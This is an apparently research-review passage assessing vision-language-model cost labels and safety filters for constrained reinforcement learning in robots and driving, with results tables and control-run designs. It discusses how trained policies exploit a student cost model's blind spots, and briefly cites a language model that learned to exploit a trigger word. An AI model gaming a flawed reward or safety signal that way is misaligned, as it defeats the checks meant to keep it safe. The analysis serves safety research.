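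That could mean the labels were accurate, but the prompt makes this doubtful. It describes the image as the view from a camera on the robot and defines the most dangerous proximity level as an obstacle filling more than half the frame. The actual images show the scene from above, and each obstacle covers about 5% of the workspace wherever the car is. A VLM that followed the prompt's wording would therefore give nearly the same proximity score whether the car was beside an obstacle or far from one.

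The threshold at which ShieldVLA's gate switches from reward to recovery also had a much larger effect than the source of the labels. With the same critic and VLM labels, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.15 reduced the cost from 4.24 to 0.08, while success stayed between 41% and 46%. At a threshold of 0.05, the policy had 46% success and a cost of 0.82, better on both measures than the policy trained on the true margin. The true-margin policy might improve just as much with another threshold, so a fair comparison would tune the threshold separately for each signal.

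### Graded scores against a collision signal

In another test, Tayal and Nambi replaced the VLM's margin with a collision signal of +1 in safe states and −5 in a collision.

| Task | Success: VLM scores | Success: collision signal | Cost: VLM scores | Cost: collision signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 54% | 31% | 6.90 | 2.80 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 68% | 65% | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 49% | 60% | 5.50 | 7.14 |
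| Franka-Reach | 45% | 25% | 3.50 | 1.20 |

Neither signal was better overall. The table shows a large drop in success on only two of the four tasks, the wheeled robot and the robot arm, although the paper's text describes a collapse on three. On those two tasks, the collision signal more than halved the cost. In household navigation, the difference in success is no larger than the variation between seeds, and in household fetching, the collision signal gave the higher success rate.

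Tayal and Nambi's explanation for the two drops is that a collision signal gives the critic no information about how close a collision is, so the gate intervenes too early. But the size of the penalty could have the same effect. If the policy is $n$ steps from a collision, the critic's value under this signal is:

$$V_n=1-6\gamma^{n}$$

With a penalty of −5 and the wheeled robot's discount of 0.95, the value can turn negative as early as 34 steps, or 3.4 seconds, before the collision. A penalty of −1 would change the formula to $1-2\gamma^n$ and shorten this warning to at most 13 steps. At the robot arm's discount of 0.99, a penalty of −5 allows a warning up to 178 steps ahead in an episode of at most 400 steps.

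A gate that intervenes this early would produce low cost and low success whether or not the VLM's scores were accurate. The experiment changed both the size of the penalty and the type of signal, so it can't show that the VLM's finer gradations were accurate. A better comparison would use the simulator's actual distances, scaled to the same range as the VLM's margins.

### What the gate contributes

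Tayal and Nambi also trained the wheeled robot without the gate, using the same critic and VLM labels but subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the critic's value was negative. This version succeeded in 33% of episodes with a cost of 7.80, compared with 54% and 6.90 for the gated version.

SafeVLA's success rate on this task was 34%, so ShieldVLA's higher success rate seems to come from the gate, not the labels. But even without the gate, ShieldVLA's cost was only slightly more than half of SafeVLA's 14.6. That reduction could come from the critic's ability to look ahead, the VLM's labels, or both.

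### A weaker teacher with nearly the same result

If accurate labels were essential, a much less accurate teacher should produce a worse policy. Tayal and Nambi trained the wheeled robot with labels from two sizes of the same VLM. The table lists the results with each teacher's AUROC shortly before contact.

| Teacher | AUROC, five questions | AUROC, seven questions | Policy's success | Policy's cost |
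|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.500 | 0.550 | 56% | 7.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.512 | 0.608 | 54% | 6.90 |

The paper doesn't specify which rubric these policies used, but it describes teacher size as the only change. The smaller teacher performed close to chance on the tested frames with either rubric. Its policy still achieved 91% of the larger teacher's cost reduction relative to SafeVLA, with a slightly higher success rate. The remaining cost difference of 0.69 is about 1.5 times the standard deviation between seeds.

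The smaller teacher may have done better on frames further from contact, since it is easier to distinguish an obstacle across the room from one that fills the view. The critic may also have averaged out some of the noise. Finally, the true cost may have influenced training through the recovery update, whose strength depends on the average cost per episode. The paper doesn't specify whether that average comes from the VLM or the simulator.

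It's also possible that the gate makes a policy more cautious even when it intervenes at the wrong moments. Constant labels couldn't have this effect, though. If every frame had a margin of 0.5, the critic would learn a value of 0.5 for every state and action. The gate would never intervene, and training would be the same as with no constraint, which gave a cost of 22.2. If the constant were below the threshold, the policy would never train on reward. The smaller teacher's labels must therefore have varied between frames, but the experiment doesn't show whether they varied with danger.

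### VLM-SAFE with and without the VLM

*VLM-SAFE* trained its driving policy with and without the student's safety score. Both versions had the same constraint on a hand-built cost. The driving score in the table is the total reward per episode, and the ± figures are the reported spreads.

| Task group | Cost without VLM | Cost with VLM | Driving score without VLM | Driving score with VLM | Routes completed with VLM |
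|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane road | 21.59 ± 3.54 | 18.75 ± 2.77 | 283 ± 30 | 272 ± 140 | 20% |
| Lane merge | 2.64 ± 0.04 | 2.48 ± 0.37 | 79 ± 19 | 147 ± 67 | 26% |
| Left turn | 3.81 ± 3.23 | 1.76 ± 0.25 | 215 ± 80 | 232 ± 26 | 52% |
| Navigation | 46.39 ± 0.11 | 42.12 ± 4.13 | 603 ± 152 | 492 ± 232 | 1% |
| Right turn | 3.67 ± 2.58 | 2.78 ± 1.86 | 61 ± 64 | 113 ± 50 | 19% |
| Roundabout | 4.09 ± 0.10 | 3.65 ± 0.05 | 104 ± 38 | 110 ± 17 | 8% |

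The difference in cost is clearly larger than the spreads only in the roundabout. Still, the cost fell in all six groups, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 64 if the score had no effect and the groups were independent. The driving score rose in four groups and fell in two.

It is harder to tell whether the cars drove more safely, because an episode ends when the car leaves the road, so a car that leaves early stops adding to its cost. The comparison with and without the VLM doesn't report how many routes the cars completed, which would help show whether this happened. In the comparison with other methods, VLM-SAFE completed 1% to 52% of routes, depending on the group. Conservative Q-learning, a method that learns from recorded driving without a safety constraint, completed 60% of right turns with an average cost of 2.00, while VLM-SAFE completed 19% with an average cost of 2.78.

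The cost limit of 10 doesn't distinguish the methods either. If the limit applies to the same episode total, all five methods in the main comparison, including those with no constraint, met it on average in four task groups and exceeded it on the four-lane road and in navigation.

The VLM's score could also reduce cost even if it didn't distinguish dangerous states from harmless ones, because it scales down the reward but not the penalty for breaking the constraint. If the average score is 0.7 and the minimum weight $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the average scaling factor is $0.1+0.9\times0.7=0.73$, so reward has 27% less influence overall, wherever the low scores occur. The developers did not report a run with every score set to 0.7, which would measure how much of the cost reduction comes from the weaker reward alone.

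### Two accounts of VLM-Safe-RL

VLM-Safe-RL adds CLIP's scores to an ordinary constrained training method. It rescales an image's average similarity to four safe captions and to four danger captions into two scores between 0 and 1, $r^{\text{vlm}}$ and $c^{\text{vlm}}$. The safe score adds a bonus to the reward:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+0.1\,\kappa_t\,r^{\text{vlm}}_t$$

The factor $\kappa_t$ is the confidence value from the CLIP audit. The danger score, averaged over the latest episodes, enters the update of the Lagrange multiplier. The update responds to:

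$$g=(\hat J_C-d)+0.01\,(\bar c^{\text{vlm}}-0.5)$$

In *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), Tetteh and Fleming argued that the second term would make the multiplier rise before many crashes had accumulated, because CLIP would detect a coming collision. Their evidence was a recorded episode in which the danger score rose several steps before contact, and a multiplier that seemed to rise faster when the term was included. In September they published a revised account, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, which withdrew the claim that the term anticipates collisions.

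The revised paper shows that the term is too small to matter. On the racing task, the average danger score was 0.624, so the term added $0.01\times0.124=0.00124$. The typical gap between cost and budget across the training runs was 15.2, about 12,000 times as large. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the recorded updates from 189 training runs with the term removed, the multiplier never changed by more than 0.00036. A larger weight wouldn't turn the signal into an advance warning, because averaging over whole episodes discards the timing.

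On the racing task, CLIP's scores showed no sign of an early warning that distillation could preserve. Tests of whether the scores rose before contact, at horizons from 1 to 40 steps, gave AUROCs between 0.149 and 0.497. Even the danger score tended to be lower before contact than at other times.

A second problem with the June results on the racing task is that the returns included the CLIP bonus. Most policies with the bonus had returns between about 20 and 64, while policies without one earned less than 2. With a safe score of about 0.635, an ungated bonus adds $0.1\times0.635\times1000=63.5$ over an episode. Excluding the bonus, these policies' returns were close to zero. In a later test of 20 training runs, with and without CLIP, none of the 1,000 episodes completed the first of the track's seven stages.

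The bonus also confounds a control from the June paper. Tetteh and Fleming replaced the CLIP signal with a score for how unfamiliar each state was, found a return near zero, and concluded that the safety benefit depended on visual recognition of danger. The settings in the September paper show that this run had no reward bonus, so its low return is weak evidence about what CLIP recognizes.

### An improvement that moved

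The safety results also changed. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a catastrophe, which Tetteh and Fleming define as a cost of more than four times the budget. MetaDrive is a driving simulator, and Bullet Car-Reach is a task in which a car must reach a goal among hazards.

| Task | June: without CLIP | June: with CLIP | September: without CLIP | September: with CLIP | September: 95% interval for the change, in points |
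|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet Car-Reach | 7.5% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

In June, the clear improvement was on Medium, which the paper attributed to merging traffic that gives CLIP time to react. In September, CLIP no longer improved performance on Medium but did on Hard, even though the June paper had explained why the method failed there. Performance on Easy became much worse with CLIP, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

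The two evaluations differ in several ways, including the trained policies, the number of test episodes and the handling of traffic. The final evaluation is repeatable because it fixes the traffic and starts a new simulator for each episode. It still doesn't test new roads, because MetaDrive divides the scenario number by the size of the training pool and uses the remainder. With a pool of 10,000, scenario 10,007 becomes scenario 7.

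Results also vary a lot from training itself. Two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 8.2 percentage points on Hard, and by 11.5 points on the four seeds they shared. The reported improvement is 12.2 points, with an interval that excludes zero, but its size is very uncertain.

Some of the improvement may come from cars doing less. On Hard, 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. But the average return improved from −653 to −468, so inactivity is probably not the whole explanation. The content of the captions seems to have mattered little. A single generic pair, with one caption about driving safely and one about being in an unsafe situation, gave a catastrophe rate of 22.2%, close to the 19.4% with the original eight captions.

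### A constant in place of the confidence score

In their CLIP audit, Tetteh and Fleming tested whether the confidence score has to match the scene. They trained policies on MetaDrive Hard with a CLIP bonus in the reward and no VLM term in the cost. One group used a fixed confidence of 0.850, the average value in earlier recordings. Another replayed confidence scores from a different episode, which preserved their range and smoothness but removed any connection to the current image. They tested every policy on 200 episodes.

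| Confidence score | Training runs | Catastrophes | Episodes over budget | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No VLM | 10 | 28.1% | 35.3% | 142.2 |
| CLIP, current image | 10 | 19.2% | 23.9% | 102.6 |
| Constant | 15 | 17.6% | 21.7% | 90.9 |
| CLIP, another episode | 15 | 21.0% | 26.3% | 109.9 |

Runs with a constant confidence score had the lowest catastrophe rate, 10.5 points below runs with no VLM ($p=0.036$) and 1.6 points below runs with CLIP's real confidence ($p=0.71$). The observed gain therefore doesn't require a confidence score that responds to the current image.

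The real confidence score may still be useful. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points between the constant and the runs with no VLM, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the real score. None of the comparisons with the replayed scores was statistically clear.

The control may not have removed all visual information, either. VLM-Safe-RL multiplies the confidence by a similarity score that also comes from the current image. If the runs with constant confidence kept that score, their bonus still varied a little with the scene. Fixing the whole bonus would be a stricter test.

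The audit doesn't explain why a nearly constant bonus might reduce catastrophes, but two possible explanations don't require CLIP to recognize a hazard. If the similarity is about the same as on the racing task, the bonus is roughly 0.05 per step. In episodes that can end early, this rewards the car for staying in the episode longer, which might favor slower driving. The bonus could also change how the policy learns early in training.

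### Control runs for a distilled cost model

For a distilled cost model, developers could keep the policy training method fixed and replace only the student's output.

| Signal used in training | What the comparison with the student's output measures |
|---|---|
| Exact cost from the simulator | The combined effect of the teacher's and student's errors |
| Teacher's labels for the same frames | The effect of distillation |
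| Average student output at every step | The effect of the signal's overall level |
| Student outputs from another episode | The effect of the signal's range and smoothness |

If the policy trained on the student's output is clearly safer than those trained on the constant and shuffled signals, and nearly as safe as the one trained on the exact cost, that is good evidence that the output contains useful information about danger in those tasks. It doesn't show what the student responds to, since a feature such as edge density can also change before a collision.

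The same runs help to find the cause of a bad result. If the policy trained on the exact cost also crashes often, the training method or the task is probably at fault. If that policy is safe and the one trained on the student's cost isn't, the student's output is the likely cause, and the run with the teacher's labels helps show whether the errors began with the VLM.

In a standard constrained method with fixed-length episodes, a constant cost does not favor any action over another, so any safety improvement over unconstrained training would have to come from another part of the method. If episodes can end early, the constant affects how long the policy learns to keep them going. Developers therefore need to report episode length and task completion as well as cost, and to tune any threshold separately for each signal.

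Policy training experiments take a lot of compute. In the audit, comparing 15 runs with the constant to 10 without a VLM could detect a difference of 13.3 points. The detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 85 runs in each group. At five to six hours per run on MetaDrive Hard, that is roughly 900 GPU-hours for both groups. Comparing the student's outputs with known labels on a few thousand frames takes minutes, so it makes sense to do that first and then use policy training to test whether the remaining errors affect the policy.

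## Behaviour outside the labelled data

A student returns a cost for any image, even one unlike those the teacher labelled. The scene may change, for example when someone paints an obstacle or dims the lights. The safety rule may change, for example to forbid touching a wine bottle that the robot was previously allowed to touch. The policy may also learn movements that none of the labelled frames show.

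Researchers have mostly tested changes to the scene, and most of their tests measure the trained policy's behaviour rather than the cost model's accuracy. Changes in the policy during training are harder to handle, because the cost model's own mistakes influence which states the policy visits.

### New colours and lighting

Tayal and Nambi tested trained policies in scenes with altered colours and lighting. For the wheeled robot, they changed the main colour to purple, teal or dark green, or made the light dim or warm, and ran 200 episodes for each variant. They made similar changes in the household tasks. They did not train the policy or the critic any further. The table gives the average cost per episode.

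| Task | Method | Normal scene | New colour | New lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | ShieldVLA | 6.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Wheeled robot | SafeVLA | 14.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Household navigation | ShieldVLA | 1.44 | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Household navigation | SafeVLA | 1.82 | 3.42 | 2.33 | 3.27 |
| Household fetching | ShieldVLA | 5.50 | 6.20 | 6.33 | 7.18 |
| Household fetching | SafeVLA | 8.98 | 15.1 | 8.33 | 12.66 |

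The paper's appendix describes the last column as an average over all five variants. For the wheeled robot, that average would be about 7.0, but the column lists 10.7. The column's figures therefore more likely come from changing colour and lighting together, as stated in the main text.

ShieldVLA had the lower cost in every condition, but its baseline cost was also lower. On the wheeled robot, the combined change raised each method's cost by 55%. In household fetching, it raised ShieldVLA's cost by 31% and SafeVLA's by 41%.

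In household navigation, ShieldVLA's cost fell under every change, and with both changes it was about half its normal level. Its success rate was 70%, compared with 68% in the normal scene, so the robot wasn't just standing still. Tayal and Nambi attribute the lower cost to the critic returning lower safety values for unfamiliar images, which makes the gate intervene earlier and steer the robot into recovery. But the finished policy runs without the critic or the gate. The policy itself may move more cautiously when the images look unfamiliar, but the experiment doesn't test this.

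Even if the critic had been running, a network can return a high value on an unfamiliar image just as easily as a cautious one. Developers could check for this in a simulator by rendering the same robot positions in several colours. The true distances stay the same, so any change in the predicted cost is an error. If a student's average cost fell from 0.4 to 0.2 when the obstacle turned purple, it would have learned to rely on the obstacle's colour.

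### Policies trained with a weaker teacher

Tayal and Nambi also compared the wheeled robot's policies trained with the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter teachers under the same changes.

| Condition | Cost, 2B teacher | Cost, 8B teacher | Success, 2B teacher | Success, 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scene | 7.59 | 6.90 | 56% | 54% |
| New colour | 8.52 | 7.80 | 47% | 51% |
| New lighting | 7.60 | 5.70 | 51% | 59% |
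| Both | 11.90 | 10.70 | 48% | 54% |

The smaller teacher's policy succeeded slightly more often than the larger teacher's policy in the normal scene, but its success rate was 4 to 8 percentage points lower in the altered scenes. Better labels may therefore matter more when conditions change, which would be a good reason to use a larger teacher even if ordinary tests show no benefit.

The evidence for this is weak. ShieldVLA's success rate on this robot varied by about 5 points between training seeds, and another table in the paper gives 51% instead of 54% for the larger teacher's policy under both changes. The larger teacher's cost advantage was 8% to 10% in most conditions and grew only under new lighting, to 25%.

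### Denser traffic

VLM-SAFE tests its driving policy on a four-lane road with more vehicles. It compares the policy with FOSP, an earlier constrained method that also uses a world model but no VLM.

| Other vehicles | Driving score, VLM-SAFE | Driving score, FOSP | Routes completed, VLM-SAFE | Routes completed, FOSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 272 | 159 | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | 196 | 111 | 19% | 9% |
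| 150 | 140 | 66 | 15% | 8% |

With 150 vehicles, VLM-SAFE lost 48% of its driving score and FOSP lost 59%, although VLM-SAFE lost more points (132 against 94). The reported spreads are also wide, at 116 points for VLM-SAFE and 72 for FOSP in the densest traffic.

The VLM-SAFE paper doesn't report the cost in denser traffic, so the test provides little evidence about safety. The comparison with FOSP also doesn't isolate the VLM's contribution, because the two methods differ in other ways. The better control would be VLM-SAFE's training method without the safety score, but the paper doesn't report that version's results in denser traffic.

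### New objects and new rules

A student that receives only an image can't respond to a new rule. If a household forbids the robot to touch the wine bottle, the student still returns the cost it learned under the old rule. Developers can change the teacher's prompt, relabel the stored frames and retrain the student. Relabelling a dataset the size of ShieldVLA's would take about 26 minutes. They could instead train a student that takes the rule as a second input.

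*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests the second approach with a critic that receives camera images and an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". The critic runs as a filter while the robot works, so the results depend much more directly on the critic than ShieldVLA's do. But the critic learned from the simulator's true distances, so the results don't reflect the errors a teacher would make.

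The researchers trained the model on scenes with a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book, then tested it with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box. Each test scene contained two objects, and the instruction named one as forbidden. A simple controller drove the arm toward the forbidden object in one run and toward the permitted object in another. An ideal filter would block every contact in the first run and none in the second.

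| Task | Objects | Touched forbidden object | Touched permitted object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing | Familiar | 26% | 74% | 48 points |
| Grabbing | New | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| Wiping | Familiar | 38% | 56% | 18 points |
| Wiping | New | 56% | 70% | 14 points |

Collisions with the forbidden object rose in both tasks, but apparently for different reasons. In the grabbing task, the filter almost stopped distinguishing the forbidden object from the permitted one. In the wiping task, it distinguished them nearly as well as before but intervened less often. A stricter threshold might therefore reduce collisions in the wiping task, but in the grabbing task it would block the permitted object almost as often as the forbidden one.

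The paper's main tests used 50 scenes. If these tests also used 50, the 95% interval for the increase in the grabbing task is about 8 to 44 points, and the increase in the wiping task could be due to chance.

New colours caused less trouble in a block-stacking task, where the instruction names the block to pick up next. The robot always went for the wrong block without the filter. With the filter and three blocks, it picked blocks in the right order in 80% of episodes with familiar colours, 82% with two new colours, and 72% when two cubes were replaced with cylinders in new colours. With four blocks, new colours reduced the rate from 64% to 44%.

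These tests are easier than they may sound. The critic uses features from a large pretrained model whose training data probably included moka pots and cylinders, so the objects were new only to the critic. The rules also kept a familiar form, either avoiding or approaching a named object. The researchers didn't test a different kind of rule, such as keeping a cup upright.

### How training finds the student's mistakes

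The student's errors can affect how a policy behaves during training, whereas they have no effect on a change in lighting. Suppose a robot arm can fetch a lid by reaching around a lit gas burner or by taking a shorter path over it. The true cost of reaching over the burner is 0.6, but few labelled frames show a flame, and the student returns 0.1. Frames of the arm reaching over a lit burner make up 1% of the test data. If the student's error is 0.5 on these frames and 0.02 on all others, its average error is only $0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0.02\approx0.025$.

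Training can then make this small gap important:

1. While exploring, the arm reaches over the burner in 1% of attempts.
2. The shorter path earns more reward, and the student adds almost no cost, so these attempts score above average.
3. The next policy update makes them more likely. If each update multiplies the odds by 1.5, the arm reaches over the burner in 57% of attempts after 12 updates.
4. The reported cost stays within budget, so the Lagrange multiplier doesn't rise. Even if it did, it would multiply a cost of 0.1 instead of 0.6.
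5. If attempts contribute equal numbers of frames, the student's average error is now about 0.29, nearly 12 times the error in the original test.

Repeating the test on the old frames would still give 0.025, because neither the student nor the frames have changed. Developers would have to test the student on frames from the current policy, with true labels.

If the student assigns a high cost to a harmless movement, the policy avoids that movement and loses some reward. Even if the student overestimates and underestimates danger equally often in the test data, its errors in use can therefore be mostly underestimates.

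Random errors cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a policy can choose among several ways to do a task, whose true costs are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The student's errors are independent of the true costs and normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. If the policy picks the option with the lowest predicted cost out of 10, the predicted cost averages 0.28 and the true cost 0.39. Out of 100 options, they average 0.15 and 0.32. The policy becomes safer, but the true cost falls only half as much as the predicted cost, and the gap between them grows with the number of options.

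### Evidence from learned safety values

The best evidence for this process comes from systems other than distilled VLM cost models. In one extreme case, a language model in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* learned to exploit a trigger word.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robotics case in which the failure labels don't come from a VLM. A simulated car must stay out of two areas, but the recorded data never show it entering one of them. When the world model simulates the car driving into that area, the predicted image shows the car jumping to a safe place. A safety critic trained on these predictions learns to rate driving in as safe. The critic's training target uses the best available action, so a single falsely predicted escape is enough for it to rate a dangerous state as safe.

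The researchers also trained a robot arm to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The arm failed in 41% of attempts without a safety filter and in 30% with an ordinary latent filter. The filter's backup policy sometimes chose unfamiliar actions because the critic overestimated their safety. The world model's average error per attempt was about the same with the filter (60.2) as without it (59.3), so the filter didn't keep the robot in situations the model could predict well.

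One protection that needs no extra labels is to limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. Wu and colleagues penalise their video generator for differing from its original version, and VLM-SAFE limits how far its policy can depart from the recorded driving. However, a tight limit also prevents the policy from learning safer or more efficient behaviour that the recordings don't contain.

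### Fresh labels during training

Wu and colleagues also keep updating the student with the teacher's scores for new videos. In the burner example, the arm would be over the flame in about 5% of attempts after four policy updates, and relabelling a random sample of 1,000 frames would yield about 49 useful corrections. After 12 updates, more than half the frames would show the arm over the flame, but the policy would already have learned the habit.

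With these updates, the teacher's average score for manipulation success rose from 1.58 to 1.72 out of 2, and the overall grade also rose. Both increases would be expected if the generator had been exploiting an outdated student. But the teacher supplied both the new labels and the grades, so the grades aren't an independent check. The study also reports LPIPS, a measure of how different a generated video looks from the real one, which doesn't depend on the teacher. It improved only from 0.176 to 0.173, with a spread of about 0.014. LPIPS can miss a failed grasp, so the small change doesn't rule out a real improvement, but it is little independent evidence of one.

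Fresh labels take extra time to produce. At the rate Tayal and Nambi report, labelling 1% of the wheeled robot's 12 million training steps would add about two hours to the eight hours of training. Fresh labels also can't correct the teacher's mistakes, such as failing to recognise the flame.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

Seo and colleagues' filter doesn't need new labels. It uses several small networks, each of which predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution $f_k$. The networks tend to agree on situations like those in the training data and to disagree elsewhere. For $K$ networks, the filter measures their disagreement as:

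$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(f_k)$$

The function $H$, a form of entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. The outcome is uncertain, but the situation is familiar. If each network confidently predicts something different, the combined distribution is much wider than the individual ones, and $u$ is large. The filter then replaces the safety margin $\ell(z)$ with:

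$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

The constant $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. When disagreement exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, the margin is negative, so the critic learns to avoid unfamiliar situations in the same way as known violations.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets limits using held-out data. Suppose there are 99 held-out recordings. For each one, the developers find a level of disagreement that at most 5% of its steps exceed. They use the 95th smallest of these levels as the threshold. A new recording from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the threshold on at least 95% of its steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar danger.

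In a driving test where the data contained no violations, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%.

The block-pulling task shows the price in caution.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
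| With the disagreement measure above | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With the variance between predictions | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Seo and colleagues' preferred measure reduced failures by a third compared with the ordinary filter, but it overrode the robot about five times as often. The simpler variance measure had slightly fewer failures but left far more attempts unfinished.

This filter measures uncertainty about what will happen next, not about the predicted cost. To account for uncertainty in the cost, developers could train several students and use the highest of their predictions. But if all the students learned from the same wrong labels, they could all predict nearly the same wrong cost.

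### Adjusting caution to observed errors

Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction of what happens next. In *When World Models Lie*, a simulated car drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

The paper's own filter instead compares predicted and observed latent states. The distance between them rose sharply when the car reached the slippery patch, so the filter searched a wider radius for the lowest safety value.

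A method called adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. It starts with a target share of misses $\alpha$, meaning steps where the actual error exceeds the radius, and updates its current allowance $\alpha_t$ after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. The experiments use a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. Each miss lowers the allowance by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

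The method doesn't assume that conditions stay the same, but its guarantee is weak over short periods. With these settings, the share of misses after $T$ steps can differ from 20% by up to $17/T$, so it can be as high as 37% after 100 steps and about 22% after 1,000. The filter also caps the radius to avoid considering impossible states, which weakens the guarantee further.

The researchers tested the new filter on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded throws that had missed and counted how many each filter rescued. When the camera images arrived late, the best alternative rescued half as many throws as the new filter. In simulation, the new filter failed less often than the ordinary latent filter under changed timing and delayed images, but it left more episodes unfinished. Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures in those conditions,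 but it often stalled the robot.

Searching for the lowest value slows the filter, which needed about 40 milliseconds per step on the real robot, compared with 18 for the ordinary latent filter. This was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second but would be too slow for ShieldVLA's arm, which has only 20 milliseconds per action.

A cost model would need feedback other than the next camera image, which can show that the arm moved further than predicted but not what the true cost was. If the encoder discards the difference between a lit burner and an unlit one, the predicted and observed latent states may match perfectly while the predicted cost is wrong.

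### Synthetic violations

Some datasets contain few violations or none, because collecting them would mean breaking robots or crashing cars. Recordings can also stop just before an accident. If an operator halts a robot rolling toward an obstacle, the last recorded state looks safe, even though the robot would otherwise have hit the obstacle.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing examples with a method called PROCO. A language model receives a description of the task and the safety rule, and writes a cost function deliberately stricter than the rule. The function must flag every real unsafe example, if any are available (up to 100). The share of safe data it flags must also fall within limits that the developers choose. If the function fails either test, the language model receives the results and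 tries again.

PROCO then trains several networks to predict how the robot moves. It simulates short continuations from recorded states, with some random variation in the actions, and keeps those the cost function marks as unsafe. A safety critic learns from both the recorded and simulated data. When the networks predict different outcomes for a simulated action, the critic learns from the most dangerous one.

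The strict cost function makes the simulation easier because prediction errors build up with every simulated step, and the robot enters a wider unsafe zone after fewer steps. If the zone begins 20 centimetres from a wall, the networks don't have to predict the crash itself, which does not appear in their training data.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. They report fewer violations than with the original training algorithms alone, and over 400% better safety performance when the data contained only safe examples. The language model writes its function using the known meaning of each state variable, so a robot with only a camera would instead need a world model that generates realistic images of accidents and a VLM that labels them correctly.

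PROCO is designed to treat some safe states as violations, which makes it overly cautious. Its checks are also limited. A function that flags all 100 unsafe examples could still miss about 3% of similar ones, even if the examples are independent. If there are no unsafe examples, the only check is how much of the safe data the function flags, which can't detect a missed hazard.

### Sending frames to the teacher or a person

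A system could also use the student for most frames and send uncertain ones to the teacher or a person. During training, the robot doesn't have to wait for the answer, so the main drawback is labelling time. If a person needs five seconds per frame, 1,000 frames take about 83 minutes. At that rate, checking 1% of the wheeled robot's training steps would take 167 hours, so it matters which frames are sent.

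Choosing only the frames where the student is uncertain would miss its confident mistakes, such as the cost of 0.1 over the burner. It would make sense to also include frames that the student rates as safe and the current policy visits often, but that are rare in the labelled data.

Querying the teacher delays a working robot. If a robot acts ten times a second and sends 1% of its frames to a teacher that takes two seconds for each, it spends a sixth of its time waiting. Stopping to wait may also be unsafe, for example if the robot is holding a pan over a flame.

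The advantage of a person over the teacher is that a person can also correct hazards that the VLM consistently misses.
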